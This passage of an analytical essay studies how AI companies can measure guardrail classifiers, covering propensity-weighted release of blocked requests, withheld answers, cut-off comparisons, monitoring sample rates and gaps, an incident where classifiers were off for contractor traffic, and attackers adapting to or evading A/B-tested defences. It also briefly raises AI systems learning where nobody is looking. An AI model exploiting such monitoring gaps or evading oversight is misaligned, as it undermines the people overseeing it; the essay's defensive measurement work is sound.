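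The estimate is also precise. With 5,000 released payments, the 95% interval for the 80,000 runs from about 78,900 to 81,100. But Stripe has two advantages over a company that runs guardrails. Cardholders dispute fraudulent payments, so Stripe learns the outcomes without having to investigate, usually within about two months. And the cost of each released fraud is limited. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for deliberately accepted fraud.

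On the invented service, suppose all traffic is on A and the guardrail blocks the 96 attacks a day that don't succeed. Releasing 5% of blocked conversations would let through 250 a day, including about five attacks. If all five succeeded, the service would have about nine breaches a day instead of four. Whether a company may do this is an ethical question, and few people would accept it for the most dangerous requests.

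### Releasing less where the score is higher

Releasing 5% of payments at every score above the cut-off is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and Stripe learns very little by releasing it. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and fewer as the score rises, down to perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. The probability of release at each score is called the propensity.

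Each released payment then gets a weight of one divided by its propensity, which is the same weighting that reviewers use when they sample risky conversations more heavily. The difference is that here the random draw decides what happens to the user, not just what a reviewer reads. The estimated total is

estimated number of frauds = sum over allowed payments of (1 if fraudulent, 0 if not) / propensity

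This is right on average. A fraudulent payment with a propensity of 0.2 enters the sum one time in five and counts as five when it does, so its expected contribution is one.

Manapat's small example has four allowed payments. Payments below 50 always go through, so their weight is one.

| Score | Propensity | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | No |
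| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Yes |

From these weights Stripe can evaluate the current cut-off of 50 and also others that it has never used.

| Block above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6/10 = 60% | 6/6 = 100% |
| 50 | 5/9 = 56% | 5/6 = 83% |
| 62 | 5/5 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% |

In this tiny sample, a cut-off of 62 would catch as much fraud as 50 without blocking any legitimate payments. If Stripe had recorded only whether it blocked each payment, and not the scores, it couldn't have worked this out.

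Guardrails are a harder case, because attacks are so rare that a single released one can dominate the estimate. Suppose the invented service releases one in 10 blocked requests just above the cut-off and one in 1,000 at the highest scores. Over a month it blocks 700 attacks that would have succeeded, 200 near the cut-off and 500 with the highest scores. It releases about 20 of the 200, and each counts as 10, so together they add about 200 to the estimate. There is a 61% chance that it releases none of the 500, which leaves the estimate at about 200. If it releases one, that breach counts as 1,000 and the estimate rises to about 1,200. The estimate is right on average, but in any one month it is unlikely to be close to the true figure of 700.

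With weights this unequal, the 21 breaches in the month with the jump carry about as much information as 1.4 breaches of equal weight. (The 1.4 is the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights.) The usual error bars may not reveal the problem. Manapat suggests bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random rows from the log, with replacement, and checking how much the estimate varies. If a month has no high-scoring breach, none of the draws can contain one, so the bootstrap would give an interval of about 110 to 290, which looks reasonable but excludes the true value.

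The company could cap the weights at, say, 100. Its estimates would then vary less from month to month, but they would be too low. It could instead release more of the highest-scoring requests, but those are the ones it most wants to block.

### Writing the answer and withholding it

An AI company can have its model answer a blocked request, keep the answer from the user, and give it to a judge. If the judge finds that the answer contains the harmful help, the attack would have become a breach without the guardrail. Stripe can't run a similar test, because it can't find out whether a payment is fraudulent without letting it happen.

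Cunningham and colleagues used a related approach on recorded attacks. They graded the complete answers for harm in about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers. They counted an attack as stopped if a classifier would have flagged the exchange at any point while the model was writing. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. One likely reason is that an attacker can read everything the model writes before the flag, which may include the useful part.

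With A live on all traffic and B in shadow, reviewers can already see the three breaches a day that B would have stopped. Withheld answers also let them see the one attack a day that A blocked and B would have let through, which shadow mode alone can't show. That makes four informative cases a day, so the company can collect the 29 it needs in about a week, though campaigns lengthen the experiment. Everyone keeps at least the protection that A already provides, and the service, which writes 10 million answers a day, has to generate only 5,000 more.

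The withheld answer has to come from the model that would have replied without the block. If a weaker model answers in its place, as with Fable 5, the company needs both answers to find out how much the block achieved. It may also need several withheld answers to the same request, since a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt.

A collection of detailed answers to dangerous requests is also worth stealing, so the company may prefer to store the grade and delete the text. For an AI agent, which acts on other systems, a withheld answer may be only the first of many steps, and the company can't tell whether the plan would have worked without carrying it out or building a realistic copy of the target.

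The main weakness is that a withheld answer covers only one turn. If an attack needs ten messages and A blocks the third, the company can generate the third answer, but it doesn't have the message the attacker would have sent in reply.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

A company can also learn about blocked conversations without releasing them or generating responses to them. A conversation that scores 0.499 is probably very similar to one that scores 0.501, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model answers only the first. So the breaches among conversations just below the cut-off indicate how many there would have been just above it if the model had answered. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

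Suppose that over a month, 12,000 of the service's conversations score between 0.49 and 0.50, and reviewers find six breaches among them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.49 would prevent those six breaches and cause almost 12,000 false refusals, or about 2,000 per breach. If a similar number of conversations score between 0.50 and 0.51, raising the cut-off to 0.51 would spare users about 12,000 refusals and allow roughly six more breaches. Because the estimate is based on only six breaches, its 95% interval is wide, from about 900 to 5,500 refusals per breach. Still, the company can use it to quantify the trade-off it makes whenever it adjusts its safety margin.

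The two-stage system has another cut-off, which determines which exchanges the probe escalates. In the shadow deployment, the full system flagged about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. If it flags almost none of the exchanges just above the probe's cut-off, escalating more traffic would probably add little. If it flags many of them, the probe is probably failing to escalate others that the full system would have flagged.

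These comparisons apply only near the cut-off. The company can't use them to learn what would happen to attacks that score 0.95, or how a different classifier would have scored the same conversations. They are also valid only if people can't control which side of the cut-off they end up on. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it passes will often stop just below the cut-off, so the conversations there will include more attacks than those just above. The company can check for an unusually high number of conversations just below the cut-off, but a few dozen persistent attackers among thousands of harmless users wouldn't noticeably change the count.

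### What the log has to contain

For every payment, Stripe records an identifier, the original score, the propensity, the decision the model would have made and the decision the system made. It adds the outcome later. A guardrail log needs more fields, because the outcome comes from a judge and the configuration keeps changing.

| Field | What the company needs it for |
|---|---|
| Time, conversation, account, and known links between accounts | Grouping attacks into campaigns |
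| Versions of the model, the classifiers and the cut-offs | Knowing which configuration produced each verdict |
| Raw scores from every classifier, live or in shadow | Testing cut-offs that nobody has run |
| What each configuration would have done, and what the system did | Finding disagreements and random releases |
| Propensity of the action taken | Weighting |
| Point in the answer at which each classifier fired | Knowing what the user had already read |
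| What the user saw, and the grade of any withheld answer | Measuring what the block prevented |
| The judge's verdict and version, and the chance of selection for review | Weighting, and checking the judge in each arm |
| Number of conversations scored each hour | Telling a quiet day from a guardrail that isn't running |

The company has to store the scores when it makes the decision, because it may not be able to reproduce them later from the transcript. To recompute a probe's score after a year, for example, it would have to run the transcript through the same version of the model that the probe protects.

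The propensities are only useful if they are accurate and never zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its staff's use of AI agents, and a summary on a security blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates. One monitor covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that uses tools, and, inconsistently, 0.02% of the rest. Each problem found at the 0.2% rate stands for 500 problems. Problems found at the 0.02% rate can't be weighted this way, because the sampling is inconsistent and the true probability of selection is unknown.

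Some non-coding use is exempt from this monitoring, so its propensity is zero and no weighting can correct for the missing data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi (2026) argues that every output should have a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. The concern there is that AI systems might learn where nobody is looking, but random review would also give every output the nonzero propensity that weighting requires.

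### What the log can't contain

All these methods start from conversations that took place under one configuration, and those conversations would have gone differently under another. Suppose an attacker succeeds under A on the first attempt, and B in shadow mode flags that attempt. An analyst reading the log would count this as a breach that B prevents. But under B the attacker would have seen a refusal and could have tried again. With 49 more attempts at a 2% chance each, the attacker would have had a 63% chance of getting through anyway. If all of A's attackers were this persistent, B would prevent only about one of the three breaches a day that it flags in shadow mode.

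The log also leaves out people who gave up early or never came because of what they had heard about A. A company can record how its classifiers would have handled last month's attackers, but it has to run the configuration live to see how attackers respond.

Privacy rules limit how long the company can keep these records. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days for its most capable models, partly because attacks can be spread over many requests. Another reason, according to ai.rud.is, is that intruders sometimes use a stolen account or access key to attack the customer it belongs to. Anthropic says it caught several such cases only by looking across many requests.

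Thirty days is a short time to keep text for an experiment. Stripe waits about 60 days just for its outcomes to arrive. The invented service needs 23 days if attacks are independent, but 19 months if they come in campaigns of 50. The judge would have to grade each conversation within 30 days, and the company would keep the verdict after deleting the text. If the company later found that the judge had been missing one kind of breach in B's arm, it could regrade only the most recent 30 days of conversations.

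Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their conversations, so nobody can re-read them, run a new classifier on them or check a judge's verdicts against them. On 24 November 2026, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a partial solution that detects misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This may be enough to catch a campaign, but an experiment also needs somebody to read a random sample of unflagged conversations in each arm, which is hard to arrange when the text is on hundreds of customers' servers. If the company leaves these customers out of the experiment, the two arms remain comparable, but the result applies only to everyone else.

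### Eleven months without blocking or logging

Anthropic accidentally ran something like an experiment on unprotected traffic, but lost most of the record that would have made it useful. In May 2025, it began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often not thoroughly enough to stop someone seeking a weapon.

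The cause was a flag that marked the traffic as internal. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of the classifiers' verdicts, so nothing reached a reviewer. If it had switched off only the blocking, Anthropic would have had 11 months of shadow-mode data, including the answers that the classifiers would have stopped.

A count of scored conversations would have exposed the fault quickly. At the 0.05% flag rate from the December shadow deployment, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or 200 a day. Contractors' traffic is different and its flag rate could have been far lower, but even a hundredth of the December rate would have produced hundreds of flags over the period. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low.

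Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could reconstruct part of the record. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 |
| From contractors hired to attack the models | 378 |
| Others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

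Staff read all 62 of the others and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the contractors' deliberate attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the reasoning, substantial help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

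This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the 378. In a footnote, Anthropic says that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a role attacking the models would have been enough. That person would have been in the group of 378, from which staff read only a sample of 30 transcripts. Even if none of the 30 was a real attack, the 95% upper limit on real attacks among the 378 is about 35.

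The scan also covered only people's messages, not the models' answers, so it could miss attacks whose requests look harmless on their own. The 1,135 flagged transcripts from known testing show that the scan could recognise many attacks, but to estimate its sensitivity, Anthropic would also need to know how many test attacks the scan missed. The scan does not show what the blocking classifiers would have done, because it used a different model with different instructions. Running the original classifiers on the same transcripts would come closer to recovering the missing log.

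One advantage of this episode over a planned experiment is that Anthropic didn't know the classifiers were off, so it couldn't have alerted attackers or anyone else to the gap. People therefore behaved much as they would have without an experiment, except for any contractors who noticed that nothing ever blocked them. The transcripts also continue past the point where a classifier would have intervened, so they include follow-up questions that would be missing if the answer had been withheld.

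But the classifiers were off for all of these contractors, so nobody can compare them with similar people who had the classifiers on. Contractors also differ from the public because they work for pay, their employers know who they are, and much of what they type is part of an assignment.

Even if we ignore these differences, the result is weaker than it would be with 133 million independent exchanges. The exchanges came from 50,000 people, and people are closer to being independent than their messages are. The scan and the reviewers found no misusers. If they would have caught every misuser, the rule of three gives an upper limit of six per 100,000 people. If they would have caught only half, the limit is 12. A service with a million similar users could therefore have 60 misusers, or 120, without contradicting the result.

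The limit also applies only while the gap stays secret. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could reach without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Nobody had announced that gap either, but the contractors found it. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

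Anthropic concluded that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi infers from this that when people claim to have got around the classifiers, there is a good chance they found traffic on which the classifiers weren't running. An experiment that compares A with B on protected traffic would miss such gaps. If 1% of the invented service's traffic bypassed its guardrails and every attack there succeeded, the service would have about one additional breach a day under either configuration, while moving from A to B would prevent about two a day.

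## Attackers who respond to the experiment

During a live experiment, attackers face a service that runs A and B side by side, unlike the service they will face after a launch. They can move to the weaker arm, learn to get past B, or give up and go elsewhere, and each response distorts the comparison differently.

### Moving to the weaker arm

If the service assigns accounts to arms at random, an attacker with five accounts has a 97% chance of holding at least one in A's arm, because all five land in B's arm only one time in 32. If every attacker finds an account in A's arm and uses only that one, all 100 daily attacks take place under A, where 4% succeed. The company then counts four breaches a day in A's arm and none in B's, and concludes that B stops every attack, even though nobody attacked under B.

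After the launch, attackers have no A accounts to move to. They make 100 attacks a day against B, and two succeed. Launching B has halved the breaches from four to two, which is a good result but far from the one the experiment promised. The distortion is already large when only some attackers move:

| Share of B's attacks that move to A | Breaches per day, A and B | Apparent reduction | True reduction |
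|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 and 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 2.4 and 0.8 | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 3.0 and 0.5 | 83% | 50% |
| All | 4.0 and 0 | 100% | 50% |

Attackers who switch accounts can even create a difference between two equally good configurations. Suppose both have a breach rate of 4%, but B's blunter refusals drive half of its attackers to their other accounts in A's arm. A's arm then has three breaches a day and B's has one. The company would launch B, but the total number of breaches would stay the same.

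Dividing each arm's breaches by its attacks corrects for this only if the people who move are typical. They probably aren't, since holding several accounts and comparing them takes some skill. Suppose 20 of the 100 daily attacks come from skilled people, who succeed 16% of the time under A and 8% under B. The other 80 succeed 1% of the time under A and 0.5% under B. Overall, the breach rates are still 4% and 2%. If all the skilled attackers move to A, A's arm has 60 attacks and 3.6 breaches (6%), while B's has 40 attacks and 0.2 breaches (0.5%). B now looks 12 times as good as A instead of twice as good.

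The company can look for signs that attackers are moving between arms by comparing the number of attacks in each. If attackers aren't moving, both arms should receive about the same number, so a 60–40 split that lasted a week would be very unlikely to happen by chance if attacks were independent. But a single large campaign could produce the same split, and the check works only if the judge recognises failed attacks equally well in both arms.

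The best-equipped attackers are certain to have accounts in both arms. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days, and that Moonshot used a network of 5,380.

### Getting better at beating B

Attackers have had months to practise against A but no time to practise against B, so a new configuration can look good because it is new. In this invented example, B wins a two-week test but is still the worse choice. A's breach rate stays at 4%. B detects the wording of last month's attacks very well but not much else. Its breach rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day as attackers find new wordings, until it levels off at 6% after 50 days.

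In the two-week test, A's arm has 28 breaches and B's has about 12. Two identical configurations would produce such an uneven split less than 2% of the time, so the company launches B. But B's breach rate passes A's after 30 days. If B had handled all the traffic from its first day, its total breaches would catch up with A's after about nine weeks and reach about 2,060 in the first year, against 1,460 under A.

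The test contains almost no warning of this. B's arm has about five breaches in the first week and seven in the second, a difference too small to suggest a trend.

A's breach rate may also have started at 1% before rising to 4%, in which case the company is comparing an old defence with a new one and attributing the effect of age to the design. The company could also use this effect by replacing its defence regularly. If every new configuration starts at 1% and gets worse by 0.1 points a day, replacing it every 30 days keeps the average breach rate at about 2.5%, although each configuration would eventually reach 6% if left in place. This works only if the configurations differ enough that practice against one gives attackers little help against the next.

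Some companies already retrain their guardrails this quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system at the security company Sangfor that updated its guardrail for 14 of 15 new kinds of threat within two months, without manual work on each one. On six emerging threats, the retrained guardrail outperformed fixed ones up to five times its size. Attackers are automating too. In one espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A similar loop used against a guardrail could shorten B's good period from weeks to days.

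Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers could adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found this for both jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the gap. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, so a ranking based on fixed attacks may not hold once attackers adapt. A short live test falls between a fixed test and a fully adaptive one, because its attackers can adapt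 but have had little time to do so.

### Giving up or going elsewhere

B may also discourage people from attacking at all. If attackers in B's arm give up after a few refusals, the company will see fewer attacks and breaches there. But deterrence also works through reputation. People who hear that the service has become harder to attack stay away from both arms, because they don't know which one they would be in.

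Suppose that launching B would eventually drive away 40% of attackers. The other 60 attacks a day would cause 1.2 breaches, 70% fewer than the four under A. During the experiment, with B on only half the traffic, word spreads more slowly and 20% of attackers leave each arm. That leaves 1.6 breaches a day under A and 0.8 under B, so the company measures a 50% reduction and underestimates the effect of a launch.

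However, the 40 daily attacks that leave the service may continue on another one. If 4% of them succeed there, they cause 1.6 breaches a day, and the total across both services falls only from 4 to 2.8. The launch then reduces breaches by 70% on the company's own service, by 50% according to the experiment, and by 30% across both services.

Anthropic observed one clear case of displacement. Zhipu first tried to extract Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities, gave up because the safeguards were degrading its results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's leading model. Its employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic could see part of this shift only because some of the attacks moved to another Anthropic model.

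### When knowledge crosses between the arms

Attackers can also carry what they learn from one arm to the other, which makes B look worse than it is. More attacks succeed under A, so attackers can more easily find promising techniques there before trying them on B. Suppose B's breach rate would be 2% if attackers had only B to practise on, but rises to 3% because they can practise on A. With equal attacks in both arms, the company counts 2 breaches a day under A and 1.5 under B. It measures a 25% reduction instead of 50%, and needs 109 days instead of 23 to detect the difference.

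The company can also transfer knowledge between the arms. If it retrains the classifiers in both arms on attacks that either arm caught, A's classifier improves by training on attacks that B caught, and the gap between the arms narrows. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) addresses this problem for ordinary product experiments, where data from both arms often train the same model.

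The effects of knowledge and movement may cancel out. If practice on A raises B's breach rate to 3% and a fifth of B's attacks move to A, A has 2.4 breaches a day and B has 1.2. The company measures a 50% reduction, which is correct only by luck. Without separate estimates of both effects, it can't tell whether its result is too high or too low.

### The theory behind these effects

The standard analysis of an experiment assumes that what happens on one account depends only on that account's own configuration. When the outcome also depends on what other accounts get, statisticians speak of interference. If Yᵢ is the number of breaches on account i, the company wants to know

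effect of a launch = average of Yᵢ(B, B, …, B) − average of Yᵢ(A, A, …, A)

where the letters in brackets are the configurations of all the accounts. An experiment shows neither of these worlds. It compares A accounts with B accounts inside a single mixed world, and with n accounts there are 2ⁿ possible mixtures, each of which could have different outcomes. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, describe the problem in online advertising, where automated bidders react to each other and so bias experiments on the auction.

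Estimating the effect of a launch requires some assumption about who affects whom. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) assumes that people affect each other less the farther apart they are, which makes sense for a ride-sharing company testing prices. Distance doesn't limit attackers' influence on each other in the same way, because two people on different continents may share a technique within minutes.

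A second line of theory treats the attacker as a player in a game. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, applied this approach to spam filters. The spammer in their model looks for the cheapest change that gets a message past the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than a delivered message is worth. They point out that methods for data that drift over time don't solve the problem, because those methods don't allow the drift to depend on the classifier.

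In this model, the cost of getting past a guardrail matters more than how many current attacks it catches. Suppose a breach is worth $200 to an attacker, and disguising a request costs $50 under configuration A and $60 under configuration B. B might catch all of last month's attacks, but attackers would pay the extra $10 to continue. A configuration that raised the cost to $250 would stop them, even if it caught fewer of last month's attacks. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both sides know each other's costs, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

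Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when a company keeps retraining a model whose use changes the data. They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A stable guardrail would be the best one for the attacks that people make in response to it.

They prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

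ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly its gradient can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the model converges if attackers respond weakly enough to keep this factor below 1. If the factor is 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the distance.

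If attackers respond strongly to each retrained model, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining switches the prediction between 1 and 0 forever, and it is completely wrong every time. A fixed prediction of ½ would halve the error. A company has much the same problem if it retrains each month on the technique that worked last month while attackers alternate between two techniques.

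A stable model is also not necessarily the best one, because a different model might lead to data that are easier to handle. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and best models are close together under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the stable model is arbitrarily worse. So when retraining stops changing a guardrail, the company has not necessarily found the best one.

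For guardrails, the most doubtful assumption is that D(θ) stays the same over time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Attackers remember what they learned, so if the company withdrew A in January and brought it back in June, A would face people who already knew how to get past it.

Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past economic data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Similarly, A's breach rate of 4% depends on both A and how people currently attack it, so a company that treats the rate as a fixed property of A will make bad forecasts.

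### Evidence from checkpoints, patrols and street crime

Police forces have the same measurement problem, and some have run large randomised trials. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports an experiment on drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations, chosen at random, put all their checkpoints on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated checkpoints among their top three roads, and a control group had no crackdown. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect.

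Drivers had learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. After the first two weeks, officers there caught slightly fewer drunk drivers per night than officers at rotating ones, even though they were on the best road for catching them. The more often they had checked that road, the fewer they caught. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to these data and concluded that drivers changed their beliefs about the busiest road after a single encounter with the police, and that checks there pushed some drunk driving onto the least popular of the three roads.

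The best strategy also depended on what drivers expected. In the model, the best one-off campaign put 35% of checkpoints on the most popular road. If crackdowns became a regular event that drivers understood, it was better to run short campaigns of 21 days with 75% of checkpoints on that road. A company that runs repeated guardrail experiments may likewise face attackers who have learned from the earlier ones.

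*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) measured displacement directly in Bogotá. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting, both, or neither, for eight months. If a thief moves from a patrolled street to an unpatrolled one nearby, a simple comparison counts the theft twice, as a crime prevented on the first street and an extra crime on the second. The researchers therefore sorted the control streets by distance from treated ones and used those far enough away to be unaffected as the comparison group. They also tracked crime on almost 78,000 nearby streets outside the experiment.

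They estimated that the programme prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while citywide crime rose by about 800, or 2%. The interval around the citywide estimate includes zero, but they could rule out a total reduction of more than 2–3%. Property crime seemed to move to other streets, while violent crime seemed to fall, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. They suggest that people who steal for money still have a motive to steal when police are present, while someone in a rage may calm down.

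Most research on policing suggests the opposite. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in high-crime places, 27 of them randomised, and found that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Blattman and colleagues respond that the typical study had fewer than 30 high-crime places in each arm, too few to detect modest displacement, and that even the combined evidence doesn't rule out large harmful effects.

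Bogotá's property crime is probably the better comparison for guardrails. Most serious attackers want something specific and will still want it after a refusal. They can also move much more easily than a thief, who has to find another suitable street, because they only have to log in to another account. People who attack out of curiosity may be more like the offenders who calm down, and B might deter them altogether.

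Attacks on airports and ports are much rarer. Since 2007, software called ARMOR has randomised vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, using a game-theory model in which attackers watch the patrols before choosing a target. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) considers measuring ARMOR's effect by switching it on and off on different days, but calls this "at best impractical and at worst unethical". It also notes that measuring deterrence would require knowing how many attacks did not happen.

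They relied instead on several kinds of indirect evidence. In the game model, three dog teams that followed ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six on a uniformly random one, but this result depends on the model describing attackers correctly. In laboratory games, volunteers who played the attackers did less damage against ARMOR's schedules. Police at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops in January 2009, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but not conclusive. Like a count of blocked attacks, this number doesn't show how many people got through.

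Tambe, Jiang and colleagues, in *Computational Game Theory for Security*, describe similar systems for air marshals and the US Coast Guard. Researchers evaluated the Coast Guard's system by comparing its schedules with human-made ones and asking a team of mock attackers to analyse them. Experts in modelling adaptive attackers have thus put useful systems into service without a live experiment to measure how many attacks they prevent.

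A trial on the social network X in Nigeria shows how to measure spillovers between people online. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. They grouped users who often mentioned each other into 4,253 clusters and randomly assigned half the clusters to receive video messages from Nigerian celebrities. They then flipped each person's assignment with 18% probability. Some people who got no videos therefore had mostly treated neighbours and others had mostly untreated ones, so any difference between the two groups would be a spillover.

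The messages reduced hate posts by 2.5%, but the researchers found no spillover among participants. Spillover was unlikely, since only about 3% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants. The researchers did find an effect for 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of such an account's audience assigned to the videos, reposts of its hate content fell by 2.9% among participants and 2.1% among non-participants, though the second estimate is less certain.

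These users had no reason to evade the treatment, so the trial can't show how attackers would behave. But it does give companies a reason to look for movement outside the experiment. Even if a company finds no movement between its two arms, the treatment may still be pushing attackers to accounts it left out, such as those of business customers with separate agreements, or to an older model.

### Experimental designs that allow for adaptation

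Several designs reduce these problems, but each addresses only some of them, and most make the experiment much longer. The table's figures are for the invented service.

| Design | What it helps with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising linked groups of accounts | Movement between arms | 19 months instead of 23 days, with campaigns of 50 attacks and ρ = 0.5 |
| Alternating A and B over time | Movement between arms | About 23 weeks, if weekly attack numbers typically vary by 50% |
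| Staggered rollout | Detecting movement and shared knowledge | About 70 days while B has 10% of traffic |
| Long-running holdout | Learning | About seven months, in the case where B gets worse |
| Hidden assignment | Slowing down movement | No extra attacks, but less openness with users |
| Repeated re-estimation | Learning | Only recent breaches count towards each estimate |

**Linked groups.** If the company can tell that five accounts belong to one attacker, it can put them all in the same arm. The attacker then has a 50% chance of being in A's arm and can't move to the other. But if the company links only three of the five, the attacker still has three independent chances of reaching A, for a combined probability of 88%. Assigning whole groups also incurs the full design effect. To check whether attackers are still moving, the company could use the Nigerian method and switch a few accounts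 in each group to the other arm. If the A accounts in mostly-B groups attract more attacks than the A accounts in mostly-A groups, attackers are still moving.

**Alternating over time.** The whole service can run A in some weeks and B in others, in random order, so attackers never have a weaker arm to move to. But because A and B then run in different weeks, a difference between them may reflect only how many attackers were active. If attack numbers were constant, the experiment would still take about 23 days. If they typically vary by 50% from week to week, it takes about 23 weeks. Attackers can also wait for A to return, which is a slower way of switching arms, and they carry what they learn in one week into the next. Longer periods make attackers less likely to wait but leave fewer periods to compare.

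**Staggered rollout.** A company can give B 10% of traffic, then 50%, then 90%, and check whether the results within each arm stay the same. If attackers don't move between arms, A's arm has 0.4 breaches per million conversations at every stage. If they all move to A, it has 0.8 when B has half the traffic and 4 when B has 90%, because the same 100 attacks fall on a smaller share of conversations. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) develops a general test from this idea, which doesn't require the company to know how the interference works. But the stages happen at different times, so the company may mistake attackers' learning for movement between arms. The early stages also provide little data, since B's arm has only one breach every five days when it gets 10% of traffic.

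**Long-running holdouts.** After launching B, the company can keep A on 5% of traffic for months and watch whether B's advantage lasts. In the case where B ends up at 6% and A stays at 4%, the holdout has one breach every five days, and it takes about 219 days after B's rate levels off to show that B is worse. Attackers can also find the holdout. Someone with five accounts has a 23% chance of having at least one in it, and someone with 50 has a 92% chance. A may also look better in a small holdout than it would across the whole service, because attackers concentrate on the configuration that most accounts have.

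**Hidden assignment.** If both arms show the same messages, attackers can't identify their configuration from its appearance. They can still compare results, but telling a 4% success rate under A from a 2% rate under B would take about 1,100 attempts on each account. Hiding the assignment doesn't help if a particular technique always works under A and never under B, because attackers can then find the difference with one attempt on each account. Attackers also don't need to know that an experiment is running to distort its results. If each of them tries both arms equally and then stays with the account where something first worked, about two thirds will settle in A's arm, and the company will count four times as many breaches there as in B's, instead of twice as many. Hiding the assignment also raises an ethical question, because it means telling users less about the protection they get.

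**Repeated re-estimation.** The company can treat every result as temporary and keep measuring, dropping older data as it goes. A 30-day window is long enough to detect that B halves the breach rate, but detecting a 25% reduction takes 109 days. If attackers change their methods every month, a window that long gives a precise average over several sets of methods, none of which may still be in use.

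## Staged attacks as substitute evidence

All of these designs rely on real attackers to supply the breaches. A company can also stage attacks, either by generating them automatically or by paying people to carry them out. The invented service receives 1,000 real attacks in ten days, but it could stage 1,000 in an afternoon, or as many as it is willing to pay for, and it would know for certain that each was an attack.

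In exchange, the company learns less about harm. Of the three factors in expected harm, a staged test mainly estimates the breach rate, and only for the people or programs that carried out the attacks. It can't show how often real attackers try, because the company chose the number of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues tie every breach rate to a threat model with three parts: the criteria for success, the distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and knowledge of the system. Paid testers may differ from real attackers on all three.

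| Source | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
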